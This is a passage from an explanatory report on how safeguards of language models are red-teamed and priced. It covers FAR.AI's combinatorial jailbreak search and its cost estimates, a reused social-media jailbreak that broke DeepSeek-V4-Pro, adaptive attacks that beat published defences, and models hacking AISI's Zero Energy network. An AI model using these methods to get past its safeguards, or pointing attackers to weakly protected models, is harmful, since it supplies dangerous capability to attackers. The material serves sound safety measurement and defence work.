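They started from 67 building blocks, most adapted from published papers, code repositories and online forums. Twenty-three were ways of presenting a harmful request, and the rest were additions to the prompt, changes to its format, and fixed follow-up messages. Each attack combined one way of presenting the request with some of those other blocks, which allowed more than $10^8$ combinations. The team drew 1,000 at random, and an experienced red-teamer put together another 500 by hand. All were static, meaning they did not change in response to the model's replies. FAR.AI bases its proposed minimum standard for safeguards on the same attacks.

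The team tested attacks on 360 harmful goals, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Half were technical requests that are dangerous whatever the stated purpose, and half were less technical but openly harmful. Running every attack on every goal would have cost too much, so the team screened the attacks first. An attack had to succeed on 4 of 8 goals in a domain, then on 12 of another 24. Attacks that passed both screens were then tried on all 72 goals, and an attack counted as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on at least 54 (75%).

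| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert attacks | Average spending per jailbreak found at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found; estimated above $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found; estimated above $14,000 |

These totals include any attack that was universal in at least one domain, as were more than three quarters of the expert's attacks on Grok 4.5. The two methods ranked the combinations of model and domain almost identically, so the expert mostly strengthened attacks on weak points that the random search had already found.

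The true counts are probably somewhat higher, because a human check of 600 responses found that the automated judges had missed 24% of the real successes and wrongly reported success on only 2.3% of the failures. But the judges assessed whether an answer was specific and relevant, not whether it was correct, so a universal jailbreak here reliably produces detailed answers that may not be accurate enough to help someone do harm.

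Biology was the exception, with no universal attack on any of the four models, so *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* overstates the result when it describes the $58 attack on Grok 4.5 as working in every domain. The team also sent the harmful requests without a jailbreak and recorded how many each company's system blocked before the model wrote anything. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the system blocked at least 97% in biology and none in cyber and explosives. Grok 4.5 showed a similar split, with over 80% blocked in biology. Both companies seem to have put a filter in front of the model for biology, with much less filtering elsewhere. That doesn't prove that the filter stopped the jailbreaks, because OpenAI's system blocked few of the chemistry requests at this stage and still had no universal jailbreak in that domain.

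### Putting a price on a search that found nothing

The $58 and $278 are simple averages: the money spent on a model divided by the number of jailbreaks found. An actual attacker needs only one jailbreak, and ten slight variations on one idea are worth little more than the idea itself. So Timm and colleagues also estimated what it would cost an attacker to work through the attacks in random order, screen each one cheaply, and stop at the first that a longer test confirms. In outline,

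$$\text{cost} \approx \text{price per query} \times \text{queries per attack} \times \text{attacks tried before one works},$$

with a correction for near-duplicates. On this measure Grok 4.5 costs between $102 and $206 to break, depending on the domain, and Gemini 3.1 Pro between $307 and $581, leaving out biology.

When no attack works, the last factor can't be estimated, and the formula gives an infinite cost. The team replaced that factor with a statistical limit. If a share $p$ of all possible combinations are universal jailbreaks, the chance that 1,000 random draws contain none is $(1-p)^{1000}$, which falls to 5% when $p$ is about 0.3%. If the share were higher, the search would probably have found one. At 0.3%, an attacker would need about 330 attempts on average to find a working attack. The team used a limit of this kind in the cost formula to get its figure of $14,200.

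The figure is an average, not a minimum, so a lucky attacker could pay far less. At a share of 0.3%, someone who gave up after 33 attacks would still have nearly a one-in-ten chance of success. And 0.3% of $10^8$ combinations is 300,000, so the pool could contain many working jailbreaks even though the search found none. The figure is also a poor guide to what attackers who adapt to the model's replies would pay. Timm and colleagues left adaptive methods out because of their cost, and they note that such methods can be particularly effective against the most robust models. The figure can't be used to rank the two leaders either, since the paper gives the same $14,200 for every model and domain where the search found no jailbreak.

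### What it would take to raise the minimum

Even with those caveats, the prices show where more effort would help. If Anthropic made Claude Fable 5 ten times as expensive to break, at $140,000 or more, an attacker could still break Grok 4.5 for $58. Making Grok 4.5 as hard to break as Gemini 3.1 Pro would raise the minimum price to $278, and making both as hard to break as the other two models would raise it above $14,000.

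The middle step helps less than it seems to, because almost anyone who can afford $58 can afford $278. To stop attackers, the minimum has to rise above what they are willing to spend, which requires both of the weaker companies to improve their defences. FAR.AI argues that they could do so using defences their competitors already use and have described publicly. In the sea-wall example, this is like giving the careless landowner a cheaper way to build. If it halved the careless developer's cost per unit of protection, that developer would want 4 units instead of 2, and the careful one would find it worthwhile to match that level.

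Developers do improve their models' safeguards, though not evenly. Grok 4.3 had 10 universal jailbreaks in biology under the expert's attacks. Its successor, Grok 4.5, had none in biology, but at least as many as before in the other domains. In August 2026 F5 Labs (2026), the research arm of a security vendor, ranked Claude Fable 5 first on its index and Grok 4.5 last. F5 Labs' *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* now ranks a newer version of Grok, Grok 4.7 High, third. If that improvement extends to FAR.AI's attacks, the least protected model is now a different one. Models still differ in how well they resist attack. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports a public contest in November in which attackers broke the most resistant of 24 models on 0.3% of attempts and the least resistant on 11.4%.

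A strict minimum also assumes that attackers have the persistence and knowledge to find the weakest model, but many probably have neither. Someone who never looks beyond the chatbot they already use faces only that chatbot's safeguards, so strengthening a popular model protects against such people even if a weaker one exists. Someone who tries several models may give up, or attract the attention of a company's monitoring staff, before finding the weak one. Publishing a ranking of safeguards has the drawback of making this search easier, although it also puts pressure on the lowest-ranked companies.

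### Which models belong in the minimum

A model that will answer anything is harmless for a task it can't do. The minimum should therefore cover only the models able to do the harm in question. If $C_m$ is the capability of model $m$ and $k_m$ is the cost of breaking its safeguards, the protection against a harm that needs capability $h$ is

$$P(h) = \min_{m:\, C_m \ge h} k_m.$$

As $h$ rises, fewer models qualify, so the minimum can only stay the same or go up. Protection may be close to zero against a simple cyberattack but high against a very sophisticated one.

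In July 2026, the British and American governments tested the hacking ability of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI (NIST, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). It scored 32.2% overall, against an average of 76.2% for the top American models, according to Shen (2026) in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*. Even without safeguards, Kimi K3 would not limit protection against attacks that only those American models could carry out, but it could limit protection against easier ones.

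Capability is a weak predictor of how well a model is protected. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies, a researcher at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that capability scores statistically account for only about 10% of the variation in how well models resist jailbreaks. Some of the models that can do the most harm may therefore be very easy to jailbreak.

Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) found that attackers can misuse combinations of models that are each safe on their own, so the protection of the least protected model may overstate the protection of all the models together.

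### Models that anyone can download

The leaderboard covered only models that run on their developers' computers. Other developers publish a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training and uses to produce its output. Anyone with suitable hardware can then run the model privately, where the developer's filters, monitoring and account bans don't apply. The published model keeps its refusal training, but the user can often undo it with further training.

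Attackers don't need to go that far with one leading model of this kind. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro in May 2026 on requests about weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and terrorism. The model refused every plain request, but three simple attacks succeeded 98% to 100% of the time in every domain. The quickest took an attacker about 15 minutes and reused, unchanged, a jailbreak posted on social media for the previous DeepSeek model. The jailbroken model kept nearly all its ability in biology, chemistry and coding. FAR.AI later used a jailbroken DeepSeek-V4-Pro to help write the harmful goals for its leaderboard.

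All three attacks went through DeepSeek's own online service, where the company could in principle block them. But it cannot fix the copies that people have already downloaded.

For any harm within DeepSeek-V4-Pro's abilities, an attacker needs at minimum about 15 minutes, rather than $58. Strengthening Grok 4.5's safeguards to match Claude Fable 5's would not change that. Better safeguards on hosted models matter for harms that hosted models can enable and downloadable ones can't. The best measurements of this gap in ability are for hacking.

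AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated in July 2026 that the leading open-weight models trailed the frontier by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. The best open-weight model at the time was GLM-5.2, released that June. On 70 short tasks, it did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. On a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released the previous November. Safeguards barely interfered with the tests. DeepSeek-V4-Pro refused a few tasks, and the testers asked again. A long attack run cost an estimated $1.19 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, $46 with GLM-5.2 and about $85 with either Claude model.

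AISI warned that its July estimate could not predict whether downloadable models would match the large jump that the best closed models had made that spring. One had done so by the end of the year. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the downloadable model equalled a closed model from June on three new and better-defended simulated networks. Moonshot AI published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights in November, about five months after the closed model appeared. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* finds a similar lag using a separate index by the research group Epoch AI.

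Good safeguards on a closed model therefore give about half a year of protection against hacking that the model newly makes possible. AISI describes the gap as preparation time, in which defenders can use the best closed models to find and fix weaknesses before attackers have the same abilities without restrictions. The value of that time depends largely on whether defenders use it. The estimates cover only cyber, and the gap in biology could be longer or shorter.

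### Marginal uplift

If a downloadable model can already do something, it is fair to ask why a closed one should refuse. The marginal uplift of a model is what it adds to an attacker's abilities beyond the other tools that the attacker could use. In the notation above, if $B$ is the capability of the best available alternative, then breaking into model $m$ gives an uplift of

$$\max(0,\; C_m - B).$$

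On this view a failed safeguard matters only to the extent that the model can do what other available models and tools cannot.

A good argument for this view is that safeguards burden honest users when a model refuses their requests. Anthropic points out that defenders also need to find flaws in software, and says that if many widely available models can find a particular flaw, it is better to let Claude Fable 5 find it and help fix it. Refusing in that case stops a defender, while an attacker just uses another model.

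Anthropic built this idea into a draft scale for the severity of cyber jailbreaks. The scale rates a jailbreak on how much capability an attacker gains, how many tasks it works on, how much effort it takes to use and how easy it is to find. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools gets the lowest rating, whatever its other scores. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find the flaw at that time, when no other tool could, would have rated as severe. The same jailbreak would score zero today, because every scanner now detects the flaw. In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, proposed a rating system that also takes capability gains into account, according to *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026).

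Every developer can use the same excuse. Suppose three companies offer models with a capability of 10, all easy to jailbreak, and the best other tool has a capability of 4. Each company can point to the other two and truthfully report a marginal uplift of zero. Yet if all three fixed their safeguards, the capability available to attackers would drop from 10 to 4. Together the companies supply 6 units of dangerous capability, yet by its own accounting each is responsible for none of it. As with the sea wall, a company gains nothing by making its safeguards stronger than the weakest, and it can now also cite its zero marginal uplift as a respectable reason not to.

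Much depends on what $B$ includes and who decides. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) called this "baselining challenge" an open question. The developer usually makes the first judgement about its own model and has an obvious interest in a high baseline. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave complain that researchers who report jailbreaks face opaque internal reviews by companies with an incentive to play down the findings. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests these companies' models, so he has relevant experience but is also an interested party. The uplift argument came up again in the dispute over releasing Claude Fable 5.

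One way to limit the excuse is to count only the alternatives that would remain if every developer fixed what it could. The baseline would then include downloadable models, which nobody can recall, but not a rival's poorly protected hosted model, which the rival can repair. Under that rule, a company could reasonably let its model do what the downloadable DeepSeek-V4-Pro already does, but could not defend a weakness by pointing to the hosted Grok 4.5. The rule is hardest on developers who are about to publish weights. If they measure their model's uplift against jailbroken hosted models, they may find none on the day of release, but there will be some once the hosted models improve, and by then the developers cannot recall the weights.

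## What can be inferred from attacks that fail

FAR.AI put the cost of breaking two models at $14,200 after its search had failed to break them. A failed search alone can't establish an upper limit on a model's vulnerability. But if the testers' attempts resemble later attacks, a short calculation shows how high the success rate could be even though every attempt failed.

### The rule of three

Suppose each attempt on a system succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others. The chance that $n$ attempts all fail is $(1-p)^n$. Testers who have seen $n$ failures can rule out any value of $p$ that would have made such a run of failures very unlikely. With the usual cut-off of 5%, the highest rate they can't rule out satisfies

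$$(1-p)^n = 0.05.$$

Taking logarithms gives $n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3$. For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$, so

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

By the rule of three, the 95% upper confidence limit on the attack success rate is about 3% after 100 attempts that all fail, and about 0.3% after 1,000. The confidence level means that if the true rate were above 0.3%, at least 95% of such 1,000-attempt tests would produce a success. It doesn't mean that the system tested has a 95% chance of having a rate below 0.3%. That probability would also depend on what the testers had reason to believe beforehand.

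If $x$ attempts succeed, the upper limit is the value of $p$ at which $x$ or fewer successes would have had a 5% chance:

$$\sum_{i=0}^{x}\binom{n}{i}p^i(1-p)^{n-i} = 0.05.$$

This is the exact binomial limit, and for small counts it gives the following values.

| Successes | Upper limit after 20 attempts | After 100 | After 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.9% | 3.0% | 0.30% |
| 1 | 21.6% | 4.7% | 0.47% |
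| 2 | 28.3% | 6.2% | 0.63% |
| 3 | 34.4% | 7.6% | 0.77% |

A red team that tries 20 attacks and fails every time has not ruled out a success rate of one in eight. Successes also give a lower limit on the rate, by the same reasoning. One success in 1,000 attempts gives a 90% interval from 0.005% to 0.47%, whose ends differ by a factor of about 90.

### Rates too low to test

Supporting a limit ten times lower takes ten times as many attempts, and all of them have to fail. A developer needs three million failures in a row to claim that attacks succeed less than once in a million attempts.

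Regulators expect catastrophic failures of a civil aircraft's systems to occur less than once in a billion flight hours. By the rule of three, a test to show this would have to run for three billion hours without a failure, which is about 340,000 years on one computer or 340 years on a thousand. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) concluded that statistical methods can't establish reliability at this level. It found that reliability growth models, which extrapolate from the lengthening gaps between failures as engineers fix faults, also needed too much testing. An AI company that extrapolated from how much longer each new jailbreak takes to find would face the same difficulty.

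Later work on software safety has not overcome this limit. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* describes how the international standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for the most critical class of software, even though its writers recognise that such testing can hardly ever demonstrate ultra-high reliability. The article also cites Littlewood and Strigini, who reached a similar conclusion in 1993. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood calls the reliability levels that can be scientifically justified "relatively modest".

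A Bayesian calculation gives an idea of how modest. Suppose a tester begins by regarding every success rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely. After $n$ failures, the probability that the next $m$ attempts also fail is

$$\frac{n+1}{n+m+1}.$$

After 1,000 failed attacks, the next 1,000 have an even chance of all failing, and the next million have about a one in a thousand chance. A tester with good reasons to expect a low success rate would get better odds, but most of the confidence would then come from those reasons.

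Even very large tests have this limitation. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models, reports 5.7 million attempts from public red-teaming, counting each message as one. If all of them had failed against a single system, they would have supported an upper bound of about one in 1.9 million on the chance that an attempt succeeds. Even within that bound, about 500 of a billion hostile messages could succeed.

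In fact 157,308 of those attempts succeeded, or 2.8%. A few thousand attempts are enough to measure a rate like that quite well. The barrier that Butler and Finelli described will matter more once safeguards are good enough for developers to want to claim that only one attempt in a million succeeds.

### What the limit assumes

The 0.3% limit holds only under three assumptions, all doubtful for AI systems: the testers drew their attempts from the mix of attacks the system will face, each attempt was independent of the others, and the judges graded every attempt correctly.

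Grading errors are the easiest to correct for. The automated judges in FAR.AI's study missed 24% of real successes. If judges miss successes at random at that rate, 1,000 attempts with no reported success are equivalent to only 760, and the upper limit on the success rate rises from 0.30% to 0.39%. This kind of correction doesn't work if the judges miss every success of a particular kind, such as answers in a language they process poorly.

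Independence fails when testers send many variations of the same idea. If 1,000 attempts consist of 100 ideas with ten variations each, and the ten variations always succeed or fail together, the test amounts to 100 attempts and the limit is 3%. With a correlation of 0.5 within each group of ten, a standard formula from survey statistics gives an effective sample of

$$\frac{1000}{1 + 9 \times 0.5} \approx 182,$$

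and a limit of 1.6%.

An attacker who chooses what to send creates a worse problem, which a larger sample of the same kind can't solve. The rule of three limits the average success rate over the testers' mix of attacks, while vulnerability is the highest success rate of any attack. Suppose one type of attack makes up a share $w$ of the test and succeeds at a rate $q$. It adds $wq$ to the average, so an average below 0.3% implies only that

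$$q \le \frac{0.003}{w}.$$

If one type of attack makes up a tenth of the test, its success rate could be as high as 3%, and if it makes up a hundredth, as high as 30%. If it accounts for only two of 1,000 attempts, the formula gives 150%, which sets no limit, yet an attacker could use that type for every attempt.

Results from one kind of attack can mislead about others, because attacks differ a lot in how often they succeed. Cisco's *proprietary problems* reports that 2.74% of single-message attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.4 succeeded, compared with 24.68% of attacks that continued over several turns. A very precise measurement of the single-message rate would not show that an attacker who continues the conversation is nine times as likely to succeed. Cisco also found that successful single-message attacks clustered in a few methods and topics, so even the 2.74% is an average over attacks of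 very unequal strength.

Testers can partly address this by reporting a separate limit for each type of attack they know about, but $w$ is zero for types nobody has thought of.

### Repeated attempts

Even an accurate rate per attempt understates the danger from someone who keeps trying. On its benchmark of safeguards against chemical misuse, Gray Swan gives OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra a 1.4% chance of failing within one attempt. If every harmful goal is equally hard and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 50 attempts is

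$$1 - (1-0.014)^{50} \approx 51\%.$$

For Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon, which has a rate of 5.7% on the same benchmark, the chance is 95%.

Goals are unlikely to be equally hard, though, as the experiment on layered safeguards by Alotaibi and Ahmed showed. A convenient way to describe the variation is a Beta distribution, a family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. Suppose the chance of success per attempt varies between goals as a Beta(0.5, 35) distribution. Its average is still 1.4%, but half of the goals have a chance below 0.65%, and about one in 15 has a chance below 0.01%. At the other end, about 6% of goals have a chance above 5%. The share of goals that survive $k$ attempts is then

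$$E[(1-p)^k] = \frac{\Gamma(35+k)\,\Gamma(35.5)}{\Gamma(35)\,\Gamma(35.5+k)},$$

where $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. For $k = 50$ it comes to 64%, so attackers break 36% of goals instead of 51%.

| Attempts per goal | Share broken if all goals are equally hard | Share broken if difficulty varies as Beta(0.5, 35) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| 10 | 13% | 12% |
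| 50 | 51% | 36% |
| 500 | 99.9% | 75% |
| 5,000 | Over 99.9% | 92% |

The Beta curve is an illustration, and the published average of 1.4% fits both columns equally well. Testers could barely distinguish between them with ten attempts per goal. To find out which column is closer to the truth, they have to attack each goal many times and record its results separately.

Variation in difficulty protects the hard goals but leaves the easy ones more exposed. This helps a defender when the attacker wants one particular goal that is hard to reach. An attacker who would accept any of several harmful answers can concentrate on the easy goals, so 51% is too low a figure for that attacker.

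Attackers vary as well. Of the 4,508 people in Gray Swan's figures, only 1,179 ever broke a model. If every message had the same 2.8% chance of success, anyone who sent 100 messages would have a 94% chance of succeeding at least once. Some of the people who never succeeded may have given up after a few messages. The rest of the shortfall would have to come from differences in skill, or in the models and goals people chose.

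When difficulty varies in this way, repeated attempts can produce a power law. On any single goal, the chance of still having failed after $k$ attempts falls exponentially. But the easy goals fall early, and those that remain are increasingly the very hard ones, so overall progress slows down. For large $k$ in the Beta example, the share of unbroken goals is close to

$$\frac{5.9}{\sqrt{k}},$$

which means that attackers need four times as many attempts to halve it. More generally, if the density of goals near zero is proportional to $p^{a-1}$, the unbroken share falls in proportion to $k^{-a}$.

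*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes et al., 2024) reported power-law behaviour in attacks that rely on repetition. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer et al., 2025) attributed such curves to a few tasks with extremely low success rates.

A power law is a straight line on a graph with logarithmic axes, so one can measure 100 attempts per goal and extend the line to forecast the results of 10,000. This works if the goals that are still unbroken follow the same pattern. If some of them are impossible to break, the curve will level off and the forecast will overstate the risk. The forecast will understate it if somebody invents a better attack, because the whole curve will move.

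### Forecasting what testers have not seen

A test can give useful information about a behaviour that never occurred in it. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones et al., 2025) uses a query's elicitation probability, the chance that the model will respond to that query with a given behaviour. A query with a chance of one in 100,000 looks safe in an ordinary test, but among a billion users, many people may send queries like it.

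Jones and colleagues estimate this probability for each query in a sample, then use the highest values to predict the probability for the worst query in a much larger set. The method comes from extreme-value theory, which engineers also use to estimate the worst flood in a century from a few decades of records. It assumes that the distribution of $-\ln(-\ln p)$ across queries has a standard upper-tail shape, called a Gumbel tail. Under this assumption, each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies $\ln p$ for the worst query by a constant factor.

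Suppose the highest elicitation probability is $10^{-6}$ among 100 queries and $10^{-5}$ among 1,000. The exponent has shrunk by a factor of 5/6. Three more steps of the same kind lead to a million queries and an exponent of

$$5 \times \left(\tfrac{5}{6}\right)^3 \approx 2.9,$$

so the forecast for the worst of a million queries is a chance of about one in 780. Nobody has to see the behaviour once to make this forecast.

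Jones and colleagues found that such forecasts could predict harmful behaviour at up to a thousand times the number of queries they had tested. They also forecast how many queries would exceed a chosen probability when they expected to see none in the test. Since any complete answer has a tiny probability, they used the probability of keywords that indicate a harmful answer instead. The forecasts were effective in every setting they tried. The choice of curve mattered a great deal. A log-normal distribution moderately underestimated the extreme probabilities, which made it underestimate the number of dangerous queries by far more.

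The forecasts assume that later queries come from the same source as the test queries. This is reasonable for ordinary users, and perhaps for a stable population of unsophisticated attackers. The forecasts don't cover someone who studies the model and sends a new kind of query, whatever the shape of the sample's tail.

Some outputs are so rare that their probability is hard to estimate even when researchers know the distribution the inputs are drawn from. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) compares estimation methods on very small models. One method, importance sampling, draws inputs that are likely to trigger the output and then corrects for the biased selection. Suppose an output occurs once in a billion inputs, and a search finds a set of inputs that includes all the triggers but has only a millionth of the total probability. Drawing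 10,000 inputs from that set would produce about ten hits, and dividing the hit rate of 0.001 by a million gives an estimate of about one in a billion. Another method fits a probability distribution to the model's internal activity and calculates how often that activity would fall in the region that produces the output.

Both approaches did much better than always guessing the same probability, but they were far from exact. Averaged over eight kinds of input, constant guessing had an error score of 6.5 on one model and 6.9 on another. The best importance-sampling methods scored 2.2 and 3.2, and the better method based on internal activity scored 3.8 and 4.9.

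The errors can go in either direction. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) reports that for the rarest outputs, importance sampling over inputs often finds no trigger at all, so the estimate is zero. This is the worst kind of error for a security claim, because a failed search looks like a guarantee. Methods based on the model's internal activity more often overestimate the probability of rare events, because real activity has more extreme values than they assume. The paper instead breaks a rare event into a chain of more common ones. For example, a one-in-a-billion chance is the product of nine steps with a one-in-ten chance each, and each step can be estimated from thousands of samples.

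This approach also estimates an average over a stated distribution of inputs. It could show that an accident is extremely unlikely without measuring the risk from an attacker who already has the triggering input.

### Measuring the search by its cost

Counting attempts gives a single automated message the same weight as a week of expert work. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, point out that the amount of computation different attacks require can vary by orders of magnitude. They plot an attack's success rate against the total number of arithmetic operations it has used. From this "risk-compute curve", they derive two measures of how much computation the attack needs on average to succeed.

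Accounting for the computing each query takes can reverse a ranking of attacks based on query counts. Suppose attack A succeeds on 60% of goals within 100 queries and attack B on 40%, but each query in A takes a thousand times as much computing. B is then the greater danger from attackers with small computing budgets.

A risk-compute curve describes attacks that researchers have already run, so it doesn't predict the results of attacks they haven't. Ehghaghi and colleagues' framework also uses compute as a proxy for effort, which leaves out an expert's time and the work of opening new accounts after a ban.

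If a search uses up a budget of $B$ without succeeding, that particular search would have needed more than $B$. Statisticians call such data censored. The same thing happens in a medical trial when some patients are still alive at the end. Researchers know only that these patients survive longer than the trial, but leaving them out would make the disease look deadlier than it is.

To get from there to an average cost, suppose the chance of success per dollar is a constant, $\lambda$. The chance of spending $B$ without a success is $e^{-\lambda B}$, and setting this to 5% gives $\lambda \approx 3/B$. Since the mean cost of a success is $1/\lambda$, the failed search supports

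$$\text{mean cost} > \frac{B}{3}$$

with 95% confidence. This is the rule of three again, with dollars in place of attempts, and FAR.AI's price for its two unbroken models came from similar reasoning. A search that spent $30,000 and found nothing supports a mean cost above about $10,000.

Estimates of attack cost should include failed searches even when other searches succeed. Suppose four teams each have $10,000 to attack a system. One succeeds after spending $4,000, and the other three spend their full budgets and fail. Counting only the successful search gives an estimated cost of $4,000. Under the constant-rate assumption, the correct estimate is the total spending divided by the number of successes, or $34,000, with a 95% lower limit of about $7,200.

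The assumption of a constant rate fails when attackers know different things. Suppose one attacker in ten knows a trick that breaks the system for $100, and the rest can never break it. A developer hires ten teams at random and gives each $100,000. With probability $0.9^{10}$, or 35%, none of them knows the trick. In that case, the developer has spent $1 million on failed attacks and, assuming a constant rate, can report that the mean cost of a break is above $330,000.

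### Zero Energy and the choice of searcher

In December 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published a real case in which the choice of searcher changed the result completely. AISI had spent five months on Zero Energy, a simulated company network for testing how well AI models can hack. Earlier networks of this kind contained a weakness that AISI had planted for models to find. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that Zero Energy had no planted weakness, so a model had to find its own way in. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI built the network with the security firm SpecterOps and that the National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design.

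OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every attempt to get through the Zero Energy network. If it had been the best model available, AISI might reasonably have concluded that current AI could not get through it. But GPT-6.2 Astra got through in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 of its runs that finished. AISI's chief executive said the institute had expected the network to hold for much longer.

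Twelve failures by Sol would support a binomial upper limit of 22% on its success rate, while 12 successes in 12 runs by GPT-6.2 Astra support a lower limit of 78%. Both limits can be correct because each depends on how one model searches, not on the network alone. Cost estimates also depend on the model. A tester who had spent $1,000 on failed runs with Sol could have concluded that the mean cost of a break was above about $330, but the median successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168.

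More runs with Sol might not have revealed this, because the newer models searched differently. Zorz's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the newer models formed hypotheses about the network's defences, designed experiments to test them and built their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour in its earlier test networks. However, Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes AISI's view that Sol might have succeeded with more time, more text to work with or different prompting, so Sol's failures depended partly on how the testers ran it.

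The result is weaker evidence about real companies. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) stresses that the models ran with their cyber safeguards disabled. Zorz adds that nobody was watching the network for intruders, that one Windows protection was off and that the software lacked recent security updates. A configuration error also gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI had intended. Thesis9 points out that comparing five months of building with five hours of attacking doesn't show how AI attackers compare with human ones.

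None of this explains why Sol failed and the newer models succeeded on the same network. But the configuration error shows a weakness of expert review as evidence, because reviewers who approve a sound design cannot know whether somebody will make a mistake in building it.

Tests on real products show a similar but less dramatic pattern. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes challenges in which models attack current, off-the-shelf software and hardware with no planted flaws. GPT-5.6 Sol had a success rate of 14% on the easy challenges and 15% on the medium ones, while GPT-6 Astra reached 63% and 30%. A tester with only the older model would have recorded a failure rate of 86% on the easy challenges, compared with 37% for the newer one.

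## What red-teaming of deployed models has found

Stronger attackers were overturning reassuring test results years before Zero Energy. Many early cases come from image recognition, where researchers would propose a defence, attack it themselves and report that it held. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, re-tested nine defences from papers accepted that year at a leading machine-learning conference. They had full access to each network and kept to the threat model its designers had chosen. They defeated six completely and a seventh in part.

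All seven defences stopped the standard attack only by making its gradient useless. The gradient shows how changing each pixel would push the network towards a mistake, and the attack follows it in small steps. Without a useful gradient, the attack failed even though images that fooled the network still existed, and the designers mistook this failure for robustness. When Athalye and colleagues worked around the useless gradients, accuracy on attacked images fell to zero for four of the seven.

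They also listed five warning signs of this flaw, such as an attack working better without access to the network's internals than with it. Other researchers began to treat the absence of these signs as proof that a defence was sound. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, objected that the signs don't catch every case, so the list had become another fixed test that a bad defence could pass.

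By 2020, researchers expected designers to test their own defences with adaptive attacks. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) got past 13 published defences whose designers had tried to evaluate them this way. No single strategy would have beaten all 13. They concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, because each one needs careful tuning to its target.

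### Language-model defences under adaptive attack

Many designers of language-model defences went back to testing against fixed lists of old jailbreaks, or against general-purpose search programs with small budgets. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked each of 12 published defences with the method they thought most likely to beat it. They used several kinds of automated search and ran an online contest with over 500 participants. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero.

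A standard set of fixed attacks on two prompt-injection defences succeeded as little as 1% of the time. But a search that adapted to the defences succeeded more than 95% of the time against both, and people in the contest produced 265 successful attacks on one and 178 on the other. Nasr and colleagues checked the attacks by hand to make sure they weren't exploiting faults in the scoring.

These results show that the defences can fail, but not how much effort it takes to break them. Nasr and colleagues deliberately gave their attackers a lot of computing power. They also tested each defence alone, so the results don't show how much protection it would add as one layer among several. And they used different benchmarks for different defences, so the 12 can't be ranked by attack success rate.

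According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), several leading commercial models earned "Good" or "Very Good" safety ratings on a benchmark of ordinary use, but every model tested did worse when the testers added jailbreaks.

### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic has published test results for several generations of its Constitutional Classifiers, which filter requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic writes a "constitution" listing permitted and forbidden kinds of content, has a language model generate examples of each, and trains the classifiers on those examples. In the first version, one classifier checked the request and a second checked the answer as the model wrote it, so the second could stop an answer before it was complete.

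Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, invited 405 people to attack a prototype, and about 183 took an active part. Participants received a description of the system's design and ten forbidden questions. They could earn up to $15,000 for a jailbreak, depending on how many questions the model answered in at least half the detail a model without safeguards would give. According to Anthropic, the test ran for two months. Participants spent about 4,700 hours on it (90% interval 3,242 to 7,417) and submitted 113 reports. None of the reports showed answers to all ten questions, but nine showed answers to more than six.

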